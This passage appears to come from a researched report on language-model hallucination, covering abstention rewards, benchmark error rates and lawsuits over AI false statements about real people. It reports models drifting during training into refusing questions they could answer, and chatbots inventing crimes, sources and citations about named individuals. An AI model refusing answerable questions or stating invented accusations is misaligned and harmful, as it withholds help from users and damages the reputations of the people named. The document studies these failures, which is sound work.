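| Separate reward for abstaining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With the method of Wei and colleagues, the model gave 29 fewer false answers and 8 fewer right ones per 100 questions than with the binary reward. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but about 30% of the answers it gave were still wrong (18.8 out of 63.2 per 100 questions). On the hardest of the four tests, which requires combining several facts, accuracy fell from 26.1% to 15.0% and the model declined to answer 69% of the questions.

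The reward partly explains the remaining errors. *TIAR* (2026) points out that scoring a correct answer 1, declining 0 and a wrong answer −1 fixes the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. Training therefore encourages a model to answer when it has a 60% chance of being right.

A larger reward for abstaining can prevent more errors, but models respond to it very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice medical questions and a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know". Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it abstained on 41.0% of the questions. Under the same reward, Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the original models so rarely answered "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

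*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an abstention the same credit as a right answer. In theory, a model could then earn full marks by never answering, but Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another. According to the paper, this is because training also favours small changes to the model's original behaviour, and the smallest change that earns the reward is to keep the confident answers and drop the doubtful ones.

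Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalizing errors during training can push a model towards refusing every question, including those it can answer. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average and the model uses a shared internal signal to decide whether to answer each one. Points lost on hard questions then make the model less likely to answer easy ones too.

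Developers usually add a term to the training objective that is meant to keep the model close to its original version. This term can't be relied on to stop the drift toward declining, because as answers become rare, it weakens at the same rate as the reward for answering well. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress in the training record. Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A larger model eventually recovered, though they ran that experiment only once. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar collapse under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Once every sampled response is an abstention, all have the same score, and learning stops.

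Che and colleagues recommend separating the answer from the decision to show it. During training, the model always answers and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, which earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)² points, where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is highest when *c* equals the true chance that the answer is right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 points on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70 and reporting 0.5 earns 0.75. The operator then chooses a threshold and withholds answers whose confidence falls below it.

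In experiments, this method raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. It also lets operators set different thresholds for the same model, such as a lower one for a pub quiz than for drug doses. The evidence so far comes from simulations and small models.

### Do users want to hear "I don't know"?

A company may hesitate to release a model that often abstains, because its customers might prefer one that always answers. In *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024), 71 people compared pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events that were not in the model's training data. One response included an admission that ChatGPT might not know, and the other gave a false answer. Participants were told that one of the two contained false information, but they still preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices.

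In a second experiment, 80 other people also had to judge whether a sentence from the response they had chosen was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still chose the falsehood in 68.3% of cases. Such preferences matter for training as well as for sales, because developers often use them to decide what post-training should reinforce.

The finding is weak evidence about people who need an answer. Participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, had no use for the information and lost nothing by picking the false response. In their comments, they rated accuracy above confidence and wrote that admissions of ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT. In the second experiment, participants with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time and those with a graduate degree only 16%, but the 16% figure comes from about nine people and the first experiment found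 no such difference.

A user asking about a medicine or a court date has far more reason than a rater with nothing at stake to want a model to admit that it doesn't know. The study suggests that developers should not rely on such raters' quick judgments to decide how to balance confidence and honesty.

### Models that are sure and wrong

Language models often give false answers with high confidence, and methods that abstain only below a confidence threshold don't prevent these errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that this can happen even when a model has the correct information. In *HACK* (2025), 9% to 43% of errors on facts that a model could otherwise state correctly came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

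The same problem limits consistency checks, which cannot catch a mistake that a model makes twice. In the SimpleQA experiment, the models still answered between 9% and 20% of all questions wrongly after the check. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested models on pairs of contradictory sources, where the right response was to abstain. A filter blocked answers that changed between repetitions or rephrasings, or that had little support in the supplied text. It missed seven of the ten cases for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models had picked one source and repeated its claim. When simply instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, both models abstained in all ten cases, but each also declined one of ten questions it could have answered. Ten questions per category are too few for firm percentages, and both models are old.

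Such filters are also likely to miss popular misconceptions, since a model that has learned one from its training text can repeat it however the question is phrased. Raising the threshold or repeating the question more times will not catch these errors.

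## How often current models err

Error rates depend heavily on the questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without searching the web, get about 1% of their claims wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects. On the paper's own, harder test, 91% of GPT-5's claims about scientific research cited a source that didn't exist or didn't support the claim.

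### Recall without search

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built AA-Omniscience to measure what models can recall without documents or a search engine. Jackson and colleagues used a program running on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative sources in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. The program then revised or discarded ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the revised version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the test was hard enough.

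The prompt instructs the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify the penalty. A second model grades the responses. For a question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and an admission of uncertainty counts as no attempt. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones.

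The questions are deliberately hard, so the results overstate how often models err on everyday questions. The results are more useful for comparing models, although GPT-5 may have a slight advantage on questions it wrote. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

### The leading models in December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. It declined the other 9% or answered them only partly. Its hallucination rate, which on this test is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, was therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

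Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. That rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so Carbon's wrong answers make up an even smaller share of all questions. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the third of which is 64. Carbon therefore scored at most 64, which means it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly and between 1.4% and 4% of them wrongly.

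| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 79% | At most about 65% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | About 12% | About 1.4% to 4% |
| Wrong answers, share of non-correct responses | About 57% | 4% |
| Net score | 67 | At most 64 |

Fable thus gave roughly three to nine times as many wrong answers as Carbon, and at least 14 more right answers per 100 questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Fable would then score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while a program that always declines would score 0. Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Fable might decline more often if the prompt stated such a penalty, but the four models in the open-rubric experiment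 declined far too rarely.

A low hallucination rate is not sufficient either, since a model with very little knowledge can have one. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but only 1.7 billion parameters, and Jackson and colleagues found that small models generally have much less knowledge than large ones.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable correctly answered another 5% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, and made no new mistakes. Its net score would rise from 67 to 72, and its errors per question would stay at 12%. But its hallucination rate would jump from 57% to 75%, because that 12% would be divided by the 16% of questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall ranking of models, and the hallucination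 rate, subtracted from one, a weight of 5%. The improved Fable would therefore get about 9.7 points from these two components, down from 10.0.

### Changes since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
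|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The numbers of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores. Fable gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus, although its hallucination rate was higher. Anthropic's progress on this test has therefore come from models answering more questions correctly, rather than being more likely to decline the ones they can't answer.

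At the launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, or about 80% or higher. Google's rate then fell to 4% in about a year, which is strong evidence that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they choose to.

The two years' scores are not directly comparable. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the table probably understates the improvement. The company also switched to a newer grading model in August 2026, but found that this changed most models' overall ranking scores by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

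There is little sign that developers have inflated their scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, which make up about a tenth of the original set. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### Answers with sources

Most people don't have to rely on a model's memory, because many chatbots can search the web. Search greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, compared with 49% for the OpenAI model that answered without search in the February 2026 experiment. About 3% of the test's questions or answers are thought to be faulty, so models with search have little room to improve on it.

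HalluHard tests for the errors that remain. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources.

A checking program then splits the answers into single claims and looks for the cited sources, reading their full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for a claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but the test's questions had to have answers that do not change over time.

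For programming questions, the checker judges each response as a whole and fails it if it contains even one invented package or function, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`. The error rate is therefore a share of responses for programming and a share of claims for the other three subjects.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
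|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists both models at about 30% with search, which is accurate only for Claude. Each model's error rate rose with search in one subject, Claude's in programming and GPT-5.2's in legal cases. These increases of two or three points could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 600 responses or at most 1,500 claims.

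HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so these percentages are not shares of false statements. The checker also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students judged whether the sources supported about 120 claims from ten responses. They agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases, and the checker's verdict matched their joint verdict in 87.9%. An older checker that reads only search snippets did worse (81.8%), but a rate of 30% measured with the newer one is still quite uncertain. The results also predate Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

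### What search repairs

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them.

| Share of claims about research | Bad reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
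| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' answers. But GPT-5.2 was almost as likely as before to cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support. A reader who only checks that the references exist would miss nearly nine in ten of GPT-5.2's remaining failures.

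Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to file formats. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from their search results to check the details. Claude also cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore be partly due to sources that were easier to read, rather than to more careful reading.

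### How errors survive retrieval

Retrieval can fail because a model that is confident in a wrong answer may not search at all. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models sometimes ignore search when they need it and use it unnecessarily. Poor calibration also lets confident errors pass a confidence threshold.

If the model does search, it may search for the wrong term. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find only irrelevant documents. A model therefore needs some knowledge of a subject to search it well, which is one reason to keep measuring recall without search.

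The search may also return a wrong or outdated page, and a model that repeats it accurately will still mislead the user, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with corrupted documents.

Even when given the right document, a model can misread it or add details that aren't there. Paper titles and the names of software functions appear in many places online, but details of how a method or function works often appear only in the full text. Fan and colleagues suspect that this is why models often get names right but details wrong.

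Mistakes can also carry over within a conversation, because the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, and hallucination rates rose with each turn in the three subjects that require citations. They fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A user who suspects an invented reference may therefore do better to start a new conversation.

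More reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucinations. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. Because it made more claims at high effort, its hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651.

Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give wrong answers about the real ones. A little-known paper may appear in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess. Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is consistent with this explanation, since a faintly familiar name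 was enough to make the model less likely to decline.

### Faithfulness to supplied documents

A user can avoid the search step by giving the model the document. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a text in its prompt, but some models do so more often than others. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a business's own documents, publishes a ranking of models by how consistent their output is with the material they receive. It has replaced its dataset with a larger and harder one, designed to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

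Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. AI agents do 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and graders compare everything the agents produce with the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The rule is sensible for a document that a client will rely on as a whole. But the result is a share of failed tasks, which would be the same whether each failed document contained one false statement or twenty.

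Fan and colleagues object that tests of this kind partly measure whether a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text. A model that follows it does well, however often it invents facts in general. For instance, a model that answers "Paris" fails the test with the document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, even though the answer is correct. But for a law firm, keeping to the document may be what matters.

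### From rates to numbers

A low error rate still produces many errors when a service has many users. Suppose a service gives 100 million answers a day, each containing ten factual claims, and errors are independent.

| False claims, share of all claims | False claims per day | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.1% |

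The first row uses roughly the rate of GPT-5 models on LongFact's well-documented subjects. Real errors tend to cluster because one mistake often leads to another, so fewer answers would contain errors than the last column indicates, though the number of false claims would be the same.

If the error rate falls to a tenth while use of the service grows tenfold, the daily number of false claims stays the same. That total also combines minor errors, such as a misdated football match, with serious ones, such as a false accusation. If only one false claim in 10,000 accused a real person of a crime, a service with the 1% error rate would still make 1,000 such accusations a day.

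## False statements about identifiable people

False statements about identifiable people are those that readers can connect to a particular living person. A job title and a workplace can identify someone as well as a full name can. An invented crime is the worst example, but a wrong birthday also counts. Only a statement that damages a reputation can support a defamation lawsuit.

Companies can also sue over false statements, but European data-protection law doesn't cover them. The distinction between companies and people matters less for small firms, because a false statement about the business also harms the people who run it. The solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in Minnesota in 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. It alleges that an overview described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that none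 of the linked sites reported such a lawsuit. Four of its officers, whom some overviews named, are also plaintiffs, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*.

### Invention and conflation

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to the complaint that the privacy organisation noyb later filed for him.

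This kind of invention mostly affects people about whom little has been written, because facts about them tend to appear only once in the training text or not at all. One plausible reason for the invented murders is that private citizens seldom get into the news unless something terrible has happened, so a text that introduces one by name is unusually likely to be about a crime.

When a model conflates people, every detail it gives about one person may be true of somebody else. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the case of a German doctor who was a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June 2026. In August, a colleague told him what answer appeared when someone entered his name and the word *Freistellung* (release from duties) in AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which AI writes full answers. According to the answer, he had harassed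 his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. The story was apparently about another former senior employee of the same hospital.

The newspaper articles that AI Mode linked as sources did not contain the doctor's name. German newspapers often withhold the names of people accused of crimes to protect them from publicity. A human reader would notice that the name was missing, but the model probably filled it in from the search query. If so, withholding the accused person's name helped to incriminate the doctor, who was someone else.

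The two men had different names but shared a workplace and a rank. A model can also confuse people who appear in the same story. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises how Keene won the confidence of a suspected serial killer in prison, so the life sentence probably comes from the suspected killer's biography. People who share a name with a criminal face a similar risk, because a search for the name returns pages about both.

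Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent claims about a person, because it gives the model sources to draw on. But it can also lead the model to confuse one person with another, by supplying damaging facts that are true of someone else, along with links that make the answer look well sourced.

### Why private people are the most exposed

Readers are also less able to recognise a falsehood about a private person. A patient who reads that a doctor has a criminal conviction usually knows nothing that contradicts it. People who look up a private person are often making a decision, such as whether to hire them, rent them a flat or trust them with an operation, so a falsehood can do harm even if only one person reads it.

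People may never find out that an AI has made false statements about them. The doctor learned of the accusations only because a colleague happened to see them. AI answers also change from one query to the next. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, advises those affected to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because it is often impossible to prove later what the answer was.

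Public figures can reply to false statements about themselves. When the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the court noted that his large audience gave him a way to counteract such statements. A hospital doctor has no comparable audience, and publicly denying a false accusation would spread it to people who had not heard it.

People ask about public figures far more often than about private people, so a model may well produce more false statements about public figures in total. Most of the Americans who have brought the best-known lawsuits are public figures, but this is weak evidence about who suffers most, because suing a technology company takes money, persistence and knowledge of the error. The risk per question is probably highest for private people with a small public record, which gives a model enough information to attempt an answer but too little to get it right.

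### Fault and publication in American law

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff must show more than a false and damaging sentence. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court lists the elements in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), her opinion on a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and cause injury. Lawyers call reaching a third party *publication*, and one such reader is enough. This requirement is an obstacle in chatbot cases because conversations are private and the plaintiff may be the only person who can be shown to have seen the answer.

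The plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to ill will. The evidence must be clear and convincing and must concern the state of mind of the people at the company responsible for the publication. Unlike a newspaper article, which an editor has read, an AI answer appears on the user's screen before anyone at the company reads it.

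Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects search engines. A search engine that links to a libellous blog is not treated as the blog's publisher, so the victim has to sue the blogger. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) points out that the protection covers information from "another information content provider", whereas Google's own model writes the overviews. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case.

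*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first of these suits to reach a judgment. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that Walters, the plaintiff in the later suit against OpenAI, was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters was not a party to the lawsuit Riehl asked about and that nobody had accused him of either. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, ChatGPT invented more details when Riehl asked further questions.

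On 19 May 2025, a Georgia trial court gave summary judgment for OpenAI, deciding the case on the collected evidence without a trial. It found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have taken the answer as a statement of actual facts. It also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued, in effect, that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent in itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault, which Georgia's defamation law does not impose. The court also treated Walters as a public figure on gun rights, so he needed evidence of actual malice, and he had none.

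The ruling protects a company that did not know about a particular falsehood, and it does not bind courts in other states. It does not settle whether a company is liable once the victim has reported the falsehood to it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware on 22 October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, that he had abused an ex-wife (who does not exist) and that he had shot a man in the leg. The tools also allegedly said, on four different days, that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the tools made up all of these claims and the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any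 of the claims are true.

If the lawsuit's allegations are accurate, the chatbot made up its accusations, since they kept changing and fit no other person's biography. Google's spokesman replied that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into producing something misleading, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. No court has yet examined the prompts.

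Starbuck says that he first complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and that his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Both letters predate all 22 statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard, but Starbuck seeks damages for statements made after Google had merged Bard into Gemini. The Bard episode is relevant only as possible evidence of what Google knew.

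On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She decided only that Starbuck could possibly win if his allegations were true, and expressly did not find that they were. Delaware sets a very low threshold at this stage. For example, Starbuck alleged that Google's AI, when questioned, had put the number of people to whom it had given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google objected that he could not call the system unreliable and then rely on it for this figure. Adams replied that the system might have been right this time, and that she could not assume otherwise before the parties had exchanged evidence. She took the same approach to the AI's alleged statement that Google had deliberately built in a bias against Starbuck.

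Such answers are nearly worthless as evidence, because a chatbot normally has no access to records of what it told other users. Asking it for a number invites the kind of plausible invention that Starbuck is suing over. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had already dismissed these "admissions" as red herrings. The post took the letters much more seriously, because continuing to publish statements after learning that they are false might amount to actual malice.

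The letters have weaknesses too. Neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know which statements they identified. Google also argued that the letters went to its lawyers and not to the engineers responsible for the AI. Adams left both points for later. Publication could also be difficult to prove. Two people approached Starbuck in 2025 about what Google's AI had told them, but his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that they would probably have to be named and questioned.

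The case now moves to the exchange of evidence. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he had joined the Capitol attack, but he dropped that suit before a court could rule, so it offers no guidance.

### Keene v. Google

Keene's case, in a federal court in Illinois, depends even more on what Google did after he complained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in late May 2025 an overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence without parole, although the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. He says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

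In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Keene has to prove actual malice because he counts as a limited public figure. On 14 October he filed an amended complaint with newer examples. One overview, from 15 June 2026, again described him as serving a life sentence. Others, from July and September, called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October, and none of these allegations has been proved.

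The examples raise the question of whether a complaint about one false statement should also cover later variations on it. Newspaper mistakes rarely raise this question, and neither American court has yet had to decide it. If Google knew in May 2025 that the life sentence was false, an overview that repeats the claim a year later looks like a failure to correct a known error. The word "kingpin" is a different statement, which Keene's first complaints may not have covered. A language model can produce so many variations on a false story that victims would have little protection if they had to complain about each one. But if one complaint covered every later error about the same person, the rule would come close to liability without fault.

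### Whose statement is it? The German cases

German courts can order a company to stop spreading a false statement even if the company was not careless, so the dispute is mainly about whether the statement is the company's own. Ordinary search results have not been treated as the search engine's own statements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2018 that a search engine does not have to act until someone points out an obvious violation, because it cannot check the whole internet and people could not use the internet sensibly without search engines.

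Munich's regional court declined to extend this rule to AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, searches for a publishing house together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's own autocomplete suggested, produced overviews that began with "Yes". They described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which mentioned neither of the plaintiffs, the publisher and its subsidiary. The overviews had conflated companies, much as AI Mode conflated the two hospital employees.

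The court held on 28 May 2026 that the overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The overviews also reworded and reordered the material, and Google alone controls the system that wrote them. The court added that the victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims. It also rejected the comparison with search, because people need search results to find their way around the internet but can manage without a summary.

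Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and it could not. Customer complaints about poor service did not show that the publisher ran a subscription trap. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the publishers lost on two points. They had the burden of disproving a less damaging claim about a debt collector and failed to do so, and another claim appeared in neither overview. The court prohibited Google from repeating the other statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

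Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The injunction is a preliminary order by a court of first instance, so a higher court may reject its reasoning. The Frankfurt regional court had accepted in 2025 that a false AI overview could be unlawful. It rejected an application by plastic surgeons, however, because the text was "ultimately not false", as PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports.

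In the doctor's case, which the legal press reported in October, the regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to a private person. The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August 2026, the day he learned of the accusations, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning in September also failed. On 24 September the court issued an interim order prohibiting the three versions of the text that he had challenged. He had sworn that the accusations were false, and the judges themselves knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

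Pfitzer quotes the Aachen court's view that Google could easily have learned the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is too optimistic, because language models often repeat a mistake when asked again. The Munich court's suggestion of comparing the text with its sources is much better. A program that searched the linked articles for the doctor's name would not have found it.

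### The duty of accuracy in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, also applies in Norway. It requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccuracies without delay. Victims do not have to show that the error damaged their reputation or that the company knew about it. But the law protects only natural persons, so LG München I could not apply it to the two publishers.

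In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian data-protection authority about the answer Holmen had received. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false statement and adjust the model so that it no longer produces such inaccuracies. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer described Holmen as a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

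That is hard to establish, because a model does not keep a file on Holmen that someone could open and correct. The story may not have existed anywhere until the model generated it. In that case OpenAI has no false record to erase, and the problem is the model's tendency to produce false statements about people who are barely covered in its training data. The duty of accuracy can be read as covering only stored data, or as also covering each answer, since an answer is itself a statement about a person. The second reading protects people in Holmen's position far more.

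In an earlier complaint, filed in Austria in 2024, noyb said that ChatGPT kept getting a harmless fact wrong, a public figure's date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would suppress accurate information too. The Austrian authority passed the case to its counterpart in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision yet, so what "every reasonable step" requires of OpenAI in these cases is still unsettled.

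### Disclaimers, links and disbelief

In several of these cases, companies have argued that users know not to trust the answers. Google told the Illinois court in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact because of the accompanying disclaimers, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). The disclaimer warns that AI "may include mistakes".

This defence worked for OpenAI in Georgia, where the evidence showed what warnings ChatGPT's users saw and how Riehl got the answer. Adams distinguished Starbuck's case because the complaint did not mention any disclaimer and Google had not submitted one as an exhibit, so she could not tell what it said, how prominent it was or who had seen it. Durkin likewise treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Neither judge ruled that disclaimers are useless, and Google can raise the argument again once there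 is evidence.

A related defence is that nobody believed the statement. Google relied on the Georgia court's inquiry into whether Riehl had been misled. Adams answered that under Delaware law a plaintiff must show only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anyone believed it. The two people who approached Starbuck had at least taken the claims seriously enough to ask him about them.

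In Munich, Google argued that users can check an overview against its links and know they should. The court cited a rule from German press law about people who read only the front page, under which a headline that makes a complete statement can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was also complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

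The Georgia and Munich cases involved different kinds of readers. Riehl was a journalist asking a chatbot about a legal document, while someone who types a name into a search engine may not have asked for an AI's answer. The Munich court's view is more realistic for the search engine user, and some indirect evidence supports it. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 keywords in which clicks on top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI overview appeared. If people visit fewer pages, they probably check fewer claims. Even a reader who follows the links may not notice that the overview has conflated two people, because the linked article can be real and accurate but about someone else.

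### Does any of these laws require zero errors?

None of them requires a company to build a system that never makes a false statement about anyone. They differ in what makes an error a violation.

| Law | Who can use it | What the victim must establish |
|---|---|---|
| US defamation law | Private people | Publication, harm and at least negligence |
| US defamation law | Public figures | Publication, harm and knowledge of falsity or recklessness |
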